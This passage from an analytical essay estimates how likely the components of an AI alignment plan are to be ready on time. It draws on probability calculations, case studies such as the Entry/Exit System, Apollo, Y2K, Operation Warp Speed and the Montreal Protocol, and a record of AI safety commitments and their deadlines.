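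Hughes found that the people quoting the 70% failure rate hadn't measured it, so ten articles that repeat it are no better evidence than one. The Standish Group's figures for IT projects at least come from a survey, whatever its faults. Hughes didn't show that most changes succeed, and the true failure rate for some kinds of change could be 70% or higher.

Even a careful count would depend on the definition of failure, as in the care-home example. Of the 25 reforms in the EU audit, 28% were incomplete in April 2025, 48% had no demonstrated results, 80% had no significant results, and 72% had missed their planned date. The 72% figure is very close to the popular claim, but using it as a failure rate would count all five of Austria's reforms as failures, although Austria completed every one of them.

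## The chance that every component is ready in time

On-time rates for projects, laws and institutional reforms measure how often a single undertaking finishes on schedule. If an alignment plan needs a safety technique, a treaty and a source of funding by the same deadline, the chance that all three will be ready depends on both their separate on-time rates and whether they tend to run late together.

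### Combining the separate chances

Suppose each of three components has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one was ready would not change your estimate for the others, the chance that all three are ready in time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Even without assuming independence, it is possible to set limits. The joint chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely component. The lower limit comes from counting failures. If three components each have a 20% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is at most 60%, and it gets that high only if no two are ever late together. All three are therefore on time at least 40% of the time. For n components with chances p₁ to pₙ, the joint chance lies between

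max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Getting a single figure between these limits takes a model of how the components are related. A common one gives each component a score from a bell curve and counts it as on time if the score passes a threshold. Each score combines luck specific to that component with a factor that all of them share, and the correlation ρ between two scores is the share of their variation that comes from the common factor. For three components at 50% each, the joint chance is then

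1/8 + (3/4π) × arcsin ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, its arcsine is π/6, so the second term is also 1/8 and the total is 25%. There is no equally simple formula for components that are each 80% likely to be ready, but a numerical calculation gives 61%.

| | Three components at 50% | Three components at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 51% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 61% |
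| Highest possible | 50% | 80% |

Correlation makes less difference when one component is much less likely to be ready than the rest. If three components have chances of 90%, 80% and 20%, the joint chance is 14% if they are independent and can't exceed 20% however correlated they are. Making the 90% component certain would raise the 14% only to 16%, while doubling the weakest component's chance to 40% would raise it to 29%.

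### What makes components succeed or fail together

Political will is probably the most important common factor. A government that takes AI risk seriously is more likely to sign a treaty, pass a law and pay for research than one that doesn't. Suppose there is an even chance that governments take the risk seriously, and that each component has an 80% chance of being ready if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Each component then has a 50% chance of being ready. If the components are otherwise independent, the chance that all three are ready is 51% if governments take the risk seriously and 0.8% if they don't, which averages to about 26%. That is twice the result of multiplying the three 50% figures.

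An uncertain deadline has the same effect, even if the components have nothing else in common. If dangerous AI arrives late, most components will have time to finish, and if it arrives early, most won't.

The record of US agencies gives some idea of how much a common factor can matter. Agencies met about 70% of Congress's deadlines for rules in 2000 and about 35% in 2011. At those rates, three rules due in the same year would all have been on time about 34% of the time in a year like 2000 and 4% in a year like 2011. The average of those two chances is 19%, whereas cubing the average on-time rate gives 14%. Using two such different years exaggerates the effect, and the rules all come from one government. A research breakthrough may depend much less on politics than a treaty and its funding do.

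Components can also compete for the same money and staff. If a ministry can afford only two of the three and picks them at random, each has a two in three chance of being funded, but the chance that all three are funded is zero. Scarce staff cause a milder version of this problem. A research programme, a regulator and a treaty inspectorate would all want to hire the people who know how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities, so a quick start on one could slow the others.

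A crisis can help a reform pass but overload the people who have to implement it. The financial crisis helped the Dodd-Frank Act through Congress, but the act required a handful of agencies to write far more rules than they could finish on time. An AI accident might likewise lead to a treaty quickly but leave a large backlog of work to implement it.

### The latest component sets the date

A plan that needs all its components is ready only when the last one is. A component that comes in $10 million under budget offsets one that goes $10 million over, but a component that arrives ten months early does not make up for one that arrives ten months late.

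The full set of components can therefore be delayed much longer than a typical component. Suppose three components each have a 36-month plan and the same spread of delays as the nuclear projects in the Swiss waste study. Each has an even chance of being finished by month 50, but if their delays are independent, the chance that all three are finished by then is 12.5%. For an even chance of having all three, each needs a chance of about 79%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5. With the Swiss spread of delays, each component reaches that chance at about month 73. The median delay is therefore 14 months for a single component and 37 months for all three. With ten components, the date by which there is an even chance of having them all would fall between month 88 and month 95.

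By month 60, each component would have a 60% to 65% chance of being ready, and the chance of having all three would be 22% to 27%. If the delays were perfectly correlated, the chance of having all three would be no lower than the chance for a single component.

When steps follow one another instead of running in parallel, their durations add up, so a quick negotiation can make up for a slow ratification. Most plans combine sequential and parallel steps. For example, inspectors can't start until there is a law to enforce and a test to apply, so they must wait for whichever takes longer, and then their own hiring and training can run late.

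Planners also often start from dates they have less than an even chance of meeting. *Twenty Percent*, in Communications of the ACM, describes four software projects at one company whose managers had committed, without knowing the odds, to schedules with only about a 20% chance of success. If three such projects all had to be ready on time, the chance would be about 0.8% if their outcomes were independent, and at most about 20% if they were not.

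### The EU's Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System is a database that replaces passport stamps for people from outside the EU who visit for up to 90 days. It records their fingerprints and a facial image at the border. The EU passed the law creating it in November 2017. eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across EU* explains that the agency built and runs the central system, but participating countries had to connect their own systems to it, install border equipment and train guards to use it.

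| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Original target, missed |
| 2022 | Revised target, missed |
| 2023 | Revised target, missed |
| 10 November 2024 | Start called off about a month beforehand |
| 12 October 2025 | Gradual start |
| 10 April 2026 | Full operation |

Gov.pl's *Full implementation of the Entry/Exit System across Europe* (2026) gives the last two dates and the number of countries, 29. The system became fully operational more than five years after the original target.

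The slowest participants can hold up the rest, as happened with the start planned for November 2024. The law required every country to begin at the same time, and France, Germany and the Netherlands said they weren't ready. If each of 29 countries independently had a 95% chance of being ready on a given day, there would be a 23% chance that all of them were ready. For an even chance, each country would need an almost 98% chance of being ready.

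The EU solved this by changing the law so that countries no longer had to start together and could introduce the system over six months. Some parts of an alignment plan could also start before every country is ready, since safety testing in ten countries is useful before the eleventh joins, but a treaty to halt AI development probably couldn't.

Even the final date needs qualification. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) announced on 10 April that the Entry/Exit System was fully operational at every external EU border crossing point except those of Cyprus and Ireland. But VisasNews (2026) relays a Guardian report from six days earlier that some biometric equipment for French checks on cross-Channel routes wasn't fully working. The problems seem to have been local, because the system had recorded more than 45 million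 border crossings by the end of March, according to eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (2026). The EU's planned travel authorisation scheme, ETIAS, runs on the same technical base, so it had to wait for the Entry/Exit System too.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known attempt to explain such delays with probability is Pressman and Wildavsky's book *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973). They studied a US Economic Development Administration project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and companies using the new buildings would hire local people. The money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground, according to *The EDA in Oakland*,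 a review essay on the book.

Pressman and Wildavsky's explanation was that the project needed many ordinary agreements, 70 by their count. If each independently had a 95% chance of success, all 70 would succeed about 3% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would still be only 49%.

This calculation makes almost every large programme look hopeless, yet many of them work. A large dam surely needs at least as many agreements as a hangar, and about two in ten large dams finished on time. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed.

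Elinor Bowen had already replied to the argument in 1982 by dropping the assumption that the agreements were independent and allowing for repeated attempts. If each try has an 80% chance of success, the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each agreement then has a 99.2% chance of succeeding within three tries, and the chance that all 70 succeed is 57%.

| Chance per try | All 70 agreed, one try each | All 70 agreed, up to three tries each |
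|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 57% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% |
| 95% | 3% | 99% |
| 99% | 49% | Over 99.9% |

This explains well why programmes usually get finished, but it helps less with meeting a deadline, because trying again takes time. If officials pursue all 70 agreements at once and each try takes three months, the chance of having them all is 6% by month 6 and 57% by month 9. If the agreements come one after another, 70 successes will take about 87 tries on average, so the programme will typically take about a quarter longer than a schedule that assumed every agreement would succeed the first time.

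The 57% also depends on later tries being as likely to succeed as the first. A legislature that has rejected a treaty may still object to it the next time. If the first try has an 80% chance but the second and third have 50% each, the chance of getting any one agreement is 95%, and the chance of getting all 70 drops back to 3%.

Bowen suggested other tactics that save time and improve the odds. Officials can combine several agreements into a package that people approve as a whole. If ten packages each had a 95% chance of approval, all ten would be approved about 60% of the time, although a package may be harder to agree on than any of its parts. Officials can also get the most influential participants to agree first, so that others will follow. Or they can reduce the policy so that it needs fewer agreements, much as EU governments did when they cut their recovery plans before the 2026 deadline.

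### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a long list of probabilities. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver as an example. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance of passing the other two should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

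Yudkowsky doesn't think it was necessarily unreasonable to give Trump a low chance at the beginning. The mistake was in the later stages. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than anyone realised, and so has a better chance in the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to adjust enough for this even when they know they should, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

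A commenter gives another example, from Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. But if that happened, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would find a way to revive people.

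Multiplying probabilities can also give too low an answer when there is more than one way to succeed. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

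These are mistakes in using the method, though, and the equation is still correct. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment on a Facebook post by Kaufman that its top forecasters used this approach all the time. Yudkowsky chose Silver's article after Trump had done well, and one forecast picked because it went wrong can't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low.

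Listing alternatives can produce the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point about arguments that an event is likely because it could happen in many ways. If someone thinks of ten routes to a treaty, gives each a 10% chance, and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The true chance could be far lower if the same political opposition would block all ten.

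The objection to middling guesses is weaker for alignment plans when the chances come from counts of past cases. But conditional probabilities become a more serious problem, because an on-time rate for treaties averages over good and bad political conditions. If governments have just signed a treaty, the chance that they will also fund the inspectors is probably higher than the usual rate for new agencies.

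Forecasters can also easily count the same obstacle twice. The share of treaties that enter into force in time already reflects those that failed at ratification, so multiplying it by a separate chance of ratification would count those failures again. Forecasters who divide a plan into smaller steps than the historical data covers usually have to guess the probability of each step instead of counting past cases.

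### A forecast built from ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the method to AI itself in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. "Transformative AGI" here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a human. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten requirements and estimate the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones succeed.

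| Requirement | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
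| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the multiple-stage objection and concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover the plausible routes and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Conditioning on earlier success can raise or lower a probability. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they think companies would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but governments would be more likely to regulate AI and rival countries would be more likely to go to war over it.

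Readers questioned whether the steps were separate. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum post about the paper, objected that the 60% for algorithms already seemed to allow for the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and that later steps reduced the total again for algorithms that didn't work in a realistic amount of time. Another exchange was about whether AI would speed up the building of factories and power stations. The paper's defence was that an AI can't help build the computers needed to create it, although earlier, more limited systems might help.

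That last question now looks much more important than the paper suggested. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI assistance had already doubled the speed of coding, though he thought the speedup might be only about 4%. By November 2026, the project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

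The 0.4% estimate now looks far too low, but setting only the first two requirements, the software steps, to 100% raises it to just 1.7%. If low running costs are also certain, it rises to 10%, and if robots, chips and power are too, it rises to 38%. The remaining uncertainty is the risk of derailment, which also depends on timing. If the technical work were finished by the early 2030s, there would be fewer years in which a war or pandemic could interrupt it, though the technology might itself make a war more likely.

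Nobody can settle the forecast before 2043, since robots and factories could still take longer than software. But the paper's estimates seem to have been too low because its authors expected AI to contribute less to further progress than now seems likely. Errors with a common cause like this compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of ten probabilities is a fifth too low, their product is only about a ninth of what it should be. With three probabilities, the same error roughly halves the product.

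## Large programmes that met their deadlines

Some large programmes have met their deadlines. Five of the best-known examples are the euro, the year-2000 computer repairs, Apollo, Operation Warp Speed and the Montreal Protocol, though not all of them delivered everything they had promised. Supporters of an alignment plan may accept the record of ordinary projects but argue that governments would treat AI safety more like the Moon landing or the COVID-19 vaccines. A plan that shared whatever kept these programmes on schedule might deserve better odds than the base rates suggest.

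### The euro

The euro was Europe's second attempt at a monetary union. The Werner Report of 1970 proposed three stages, ending in 1980 with permanently fixed exchange rates and perhaps a single currency. A series of crises, including the collapse of the international monetary system in 1971 and the oil shock of 1973, led governments to abandon the plan in practice (Danescu, *Incomplete implementation*, 2013).

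The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required countries joining the single currency to have low inflation, low long-term interest rates, a stable exchange rate, a budget deficit of no more than 3% of GDP, and government debt below 60% of GDP or approaching that level. Countries also had to make their central banks independent and set up a European central bank.

The treaty allowed two starting dates. Under the article reproduced in CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012), leaders could choose an early date if they found by the end of 1996 that a majority of countries qualified. If they had set no date by the end of 1997, the currency would start automatically on 1 January 1999, even if most countries did not qualify.

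According to European Sources Online, only four countries met the criteria for the single currency in 1996, and ministers had admitted for more than a year that the early date was impossible. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 1996 in accordance with Article 109 j* (1996), leaders formally ruled out a start in 1997.

European governments kept the 1999 date for monetary union by making painful budget cuts and applying the entry criteria leniently. Gerbet's *The third stage of Economic and Monetary Union* describes strikes in France over cuts to public services and a special "tax for Europe" in Italy, where the deficit fell from 6.7% of GDP to around 3% or less. Faster economic growth in 1997 also helped, but only Luxembourg met every criterion. Belgium and Italy had debts of about twice the limit. Leaders excused Belgium because its people saved so much,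 and Italy because its large underground economy made its debt look worse than it was.

Eleven countries fixed their exchange rates on time, and euro notes and coins followed on 1 January 2002. If the entry criteria had been applied strictly, the euro would have started on time with only one member. Governments also kept control of their own budgets. The risks of this became clear in 2010, when Greece, which had joined in 2001, needed emergency loans.

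### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Every organisation that used them had to find the affected systems, repair and test them, check that its suppliers had done the same, and prepare a backup in case something still failed.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) records that in May 1997, 21% of the critical systems in the 24 main US federal departments and agencies were ready for the year 2000. In December 1999, 99.9% were. American government and business together spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). A few systems failed. Most faults were minor and brief, but the Pentagon couldn't process data from one group of intelligence satellites normally until 3 January.

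The 99.9% figure covers only systems that agencies considered critical. Many organisations postponed repairs to less important systems or used temporary patches. The Senate committee found that most fixes abroad set computer clocks back, which left the real repair for later.

People still disagree about how much of the Y2K work was necessary. Slate recounts how quickly television commentators decided that the public had been duped. The Senate committee thought the spending was justified, but its own report includes some evidence for the sceptics' view. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, and a year later tests suggested 0.001%. Countries that began late also had fewer problems than anyone had predicted. The committee attributes this to their copying methods developed elsewhere and switching to manual operation where they weren't ready. That is plausible,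 but if the danger was smaller than people feared, an uneventful New Year is weaker evidence that everyone finished a hard job on time.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969, five months before the deadline. NASA needed a much bigger rocket, a spacecraft to reach the Moon and another to land on it. It also needed to know what the surface was like. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into it, so NASA sent 21 robotic missions in seven years to find out.

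The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. By 1965 NASA was receiving almost 5% of all federal spending, according to Aerospace America. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967.

The timing of Apollo's funding may have mattered as much as the amount. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) reports that Apollo's annual funding grew tenfold in its first few years, peaking at about $42 billion in today's money, and that NASA's staff more than tripled between 1960 and 1964. This let engineers tackle the hardest problems first. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, has averaged about $6 billion a year, with little change from year to year. In 2019 the US government wanted a landing by 2024, but by March 2026 the projected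 date was 2028.

Comparing Apollo with Artemis is fairer than most such comparisons, because both programmes were designed to put people on the Moon. But they differ in more than money, because Artemis is also meant to lead to a permanent base, and for most of its life it had no rival that seemed as threatening as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

Logsdon (2019) emphasises in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* that Apollo required no major technological innovation and no change in how people behave. NASA's engineers could work out from the science of 1961 that a landing was possible. Kennedy also kept reviewing the cost and schedule. In late 1963 he considered letting the date slip, but decided against it.

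### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. According to BioCentury, nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. Americans began receiving a COVID-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020, about eleven months after research began.

The programme needed vaccines that worked, factories to make them, regulatory approval, and a way to get doses to patients. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains how companies saved time. They ran some trial phases together, did some animal studies during human trials instead of before them, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They still tested each vaccine for safety on a small group before giving it to thousands of volunteers.

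Making doses early meant the government might pay for hundreds of millions that nobody could use. 1619 Education reports that Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, asked before taking the job whether it was "empowered 100%", and was told that it was. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and Rappler puts the later total at more than $30 billion.

Warp Speed easily met its deadline for the first doses but fell far short of the number predicted at its launch. Officials wanted 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. At the launch, Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) gives the number shipped by 30 December as 12.4 million, about 4% of 300 million. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million, or 21%.

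Factories were short of space, trained staff and materials, and some supplies that used to arrive within a week took up to 12 weeks. John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant, thought the companies could never have made so many doses by the end of 2020 (WGCU, 2021). Slaoui seems to have adjusted his expectations. In a journal article quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, he and his colleague Matthew Hepburn gave the aim as 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, so measuring the programme against that date means using a new baseline.

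The vaccines saved many lives despite the shortfall, because the first 12 million doses were useful without the rest. By contrast, a treaty covering 4% of the world's AI computing power would probably do very little.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s. As the science became more alarming and substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996.

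Most rich countries met the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The agreement needed national laws, chemical companies that could supply substitutes, and money to help poorer countries switch, which richer countries provided through a fund. Poorer countries had until 2010. Governments also exempted uses that had no good substitute yet, such as asthma inhalers. Russia missed its deadline by several years, and in 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China. Even so, scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around the middle of this century.

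The Montreal Protocol is probably the most encouraging of the five cases for anyone who hopes for an AI treaty, because rival powers agreed to give up a profitable technology and mostly did. But a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and those companies could sell the replacements. An AI company that stops developing more powerful systems has no obvious substitute to sell.

### Chemical weapons

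The destruction of stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention ran very late, even though the treaty had clear legal force, wide support and a fixed date. It entered into force in 1997 and gave countries ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 metric tons and Russia about 40,000, together almost all the chemical weapons that any country admitted to having.

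Neither Russia nor the United States destroyed all its declared chemical weapons by the Chemical Weapons Convention's original deadline of 2007. The treaty's members extended the deadline to 2012, which both countries also missed. Russia finished in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, the United States finished in July 2023, more than two months before a final deadline of 30 September. It had taken 26 years instead of the original ten, an overrun of about 160%. The treaty's inspection body confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023).

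Engineers already knew how to destroy the weapons, and the United States had been working on this since before the treaty. The hard part was mostly doing it safely and with local consent. US law didn't allow the army to carry the weapons across state lines to one central plant, so each of nine sites had to destroy its own. Some residents objected to burning nerve agents near their homes, and Congress told the army to look for other methods, which it used at the last two sites. Russia had less money and relied partly on foreign aid.

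### Seven possible conditions

People who want to repeat these successes usually point to features like the seven in this table. The entries are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Euro | Year 2000 | Apollo | Warp Speed | Montreal | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date nobody can move | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One authority over all components | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
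| Money without normal limits | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Parallel work on rival solutions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An existing technical solution | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Few decisive actors | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Willingness to cut scope | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |

None of the seven factors is present in all five successes and missing from the chemical weapons case. An existing technical solution comes closest, because every success had at least part of one. The chemical weapons programme did too, so this factor may be necessary but not sufficient.

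An immovable date seems less important than people often assume. Of these programmes, only the year-2000 repairs had a truly immovable one. Kennedy could have accepted a landing in 1971, and governments brought the CFC deadlines forward. Governments had made the euro's date hard to change by writing it into a treaty.

Central control was also less common than the Apollo story suggests. The Senate committee thought that managing the year-2000 repairs centrally would have been impractical with so little time and so many organisations involved. Instead, officials and trade associations shared information, and Congress limited companies' legal liability for what they disclosed about their progress. Organisations could then repair most of their systems separately.

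The programmes that met their deadlines differed most sharply from the chemical weapons treaty in scope, because they allowed exceptions. Leaders excused Belgium's debt, managers left minor systems for later, and governments exempted inhalers. The treaty required every weapon to be destroyed. By 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile. If the target had been 90%, the US programme would have been only about five years late and would have met the first extended deadline.

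Apollo is the exception, since it could not have met its deadline by delivering only part of what was promised. It had money, a single agency in charge and a narrow goal. This suggests that programmes can finish on time either by spending heavily on something that a few organisations can do or by accepting less than the original promise. With only six cases and seven conditions, though, it would be easy to find a pattern like this by chance.

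### The problem with studying successes

These programmes are famous because they worked, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose governments launch 200 urgent programmes. Half have a determined leader and plenty of money, and 20 of those finish on time. Only five of the other half do. Programmes with a determined leader and plenty of money therefore miss their deadlines 80% of the time, but somebody who studies only the 25 successes may conclude that such programmes usually succeed, because 80% of the successes had both.

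The leader and the money still raised the chance of success from 5% to 20% in this example, but nobody could work that out from the successes alone. If 80% of the failures had also had those advantages, the advantages would have made no difference, yet the list of successes would be the same.

Some failed programmes shared features with Apollo. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, President Nixon invoked Apollo when he called for the United States to be able to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. The goal had a crisis behind it, a deadline and the president's backing, but in 1980 the country still imported more than a third of its oil. The Soviet Union also tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and it had a rival to beat and years of experience with rockets, but all four launches of its giant Moon rocket failed. The Soviet programme had less money than Apollo, and design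 bureaus competed for control of it, so the comparison gives some support to two of the conditions in the table.

The Werner plan is also a useful comparison because it had much the same goal as the euro. Both had a timetable and the backing of national leaders, and both ran into economic trouble. One difference is that the euro's treaty set an automatic starting date. Another is luck, since growth recovered just before the decision on who could join the euro, whereas the Werner plan faced one shock after another in the 1970s. These two cases alone can't show how much each difference mattered.

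Logsdon has changed his mind about how far Apollo can serve as a model. In 1970 he proposed four conditions for a wise decision to start something similar:

1. the goal must almost certainly be feasible;
2. people must have debated it long enough to show who supports and opposes it;
3. a crisis or challenge must make it politically possible; and
4. leaders must have both the will to start it and the skill to choose the right moment.

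He thought then that it would be easy to find other suitable goals. Nearly 50 years later he called this "remarkably optimistic or remarkably naïve, probably both". He is now inclined to think that Apollo was close to unique, and that no other large civilian programme in the United States had succeeded in the previous forty years. He says most other big goals need new technology, changes in people's behaviour, or both. The war on cancer needed both research breakthroughs and millions of people to stop smoking.

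His claim about the previous forty years seems too strong, given the year-2000 repairs. Warp Speed began the year after he made the claim, but it fits his explanation fairly well. The part that depended on scientists went faster than almost anyone expected, but the parts that depended on supply chains, state health departments and people's willingness to be vaccinated went less smoothly.

A better test would list urgent programmes on the day governments announced them, record which conditions each one had, and follow all of them to the end. It would need to include forgotten ones, such as the human space exploration plans that American presidents announced in 1989, 2004 and 2010 and that Congress never properly funded.

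### What a plan's authors can arrange

Alignment planners have some control over a few of these conditions. They can include rival solutions, as Warp Speed did. It aimed to back eight vaccines and had six in its portfolio by January 2021. If each of the six had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 95%. The vaccines all targeted the same protein on the virus, so their chances weren't independent, but backing six was still much safer than backing one. Funding several safety techniques is therefore an advantage, provided they don't all depend on the same untested assumption.

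Authors can also recommend starting later steps before the earlier ones are certain. A government could train inspectors and build equipment to monitor data centres before it signed a treaty, just as companies made vaccine doses before the trials ended. Some of the money spent early might be wasted, and somebody has to be willing to defend that.

The terms of a treaty or law can also help it meet its deadline. The euro could start without waiting for a majority of countries, and the Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with those that didn't. A plan can also say in advance which parts to drop if time runs short. Agencies did this with the year-2000 repairs by fixing critical systems first. This is safer than cutting whatever is late, because the late part may be the most important.

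Alignment planners have little control over other conditions. They can't make a safety technique exist, create a crisis at a convenient time, or put one authority in charge of both the American and Chinese governments. They can ask for funding on the scale of Apollo, but Kennedy got that funding because he and Congress believed the country was in a race. In AI, a race might push governments to spend more on making systems powerful and less on making them safe.

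The deadlines also differ. Programmers knew for decades when the year 2000 would begin, so they could work backwards from it and decide what to leave out. Nobody knows when an alignment plan must be ready. Governments could choose an early date and make it hard to change, as they did with the euro, but they would have to keep to it without the pressure of a visible deadline. Even a legally binding date can easily slip when missing it brings no immediate disaster, as happened with the chemical weapons programme.

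## AI safety promises and AI laws measured against their own dates

AI companies and governments have also made promises about AI safety with specific deadlines. These resemble the parts of an alignment plan more closely than dams or welfare reforms do, because they involve the same technology and many of the same people. But there are far fewer of them, and most are only a few years old.

The table below lists commitments on AI safety or governance that had a target date from the start. By 5 December 2026, each had either reached that date or already been completed, rescheduled or dropped. The same conditions apply to successes and failures. The list is incomplete, and famous promises are more likely to be on it than obscure ones. Seven smaller goals from the AI company Anthropic also meet these conditions and are in a separate table further down.

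| Commitment | Promised date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the alignment of superintelligence | July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | Not yet due |
| 16 companies: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | 10 had published by March 2025 | Over a year in some cases |
| EU: bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Took effect | None |
| EU: technical standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | Over 8 months |
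| EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
| EU: rules for general-purpose AI | 2 August 2025 | Took effect | None |
| EU: each country names its enforcement authorities | 2 August 2025 | Many countries missed the date | Varies |
| EU: rules for high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | Negotiators agreed on December 2027 | 16 months |
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Took effect | None |
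| Colorado: act on AI discrimination | 1 February 2026 | First moved to 30 June 2026 | At least 5 months |
| US: early tasks in the 2023 executive order | July 2024 | White House reported all complete | None reported |

### Two technical goals

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

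The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and then use a lot of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI set a demanding test for success, which was to convince other researchers with evidence and arguments that the problem was solved.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. It had lasted ten months, about a fifth of the planned time. Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got the promised computing power. The promise was loosely worded. It spread the 20% over four years, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could still have kept it later. The deadline for the goal itself has not passed yet either. But any plan that relied on this team would have lost it in the first year, long before a missed deadline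 could have shown a problem.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, might reveal a dangerous tendency that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

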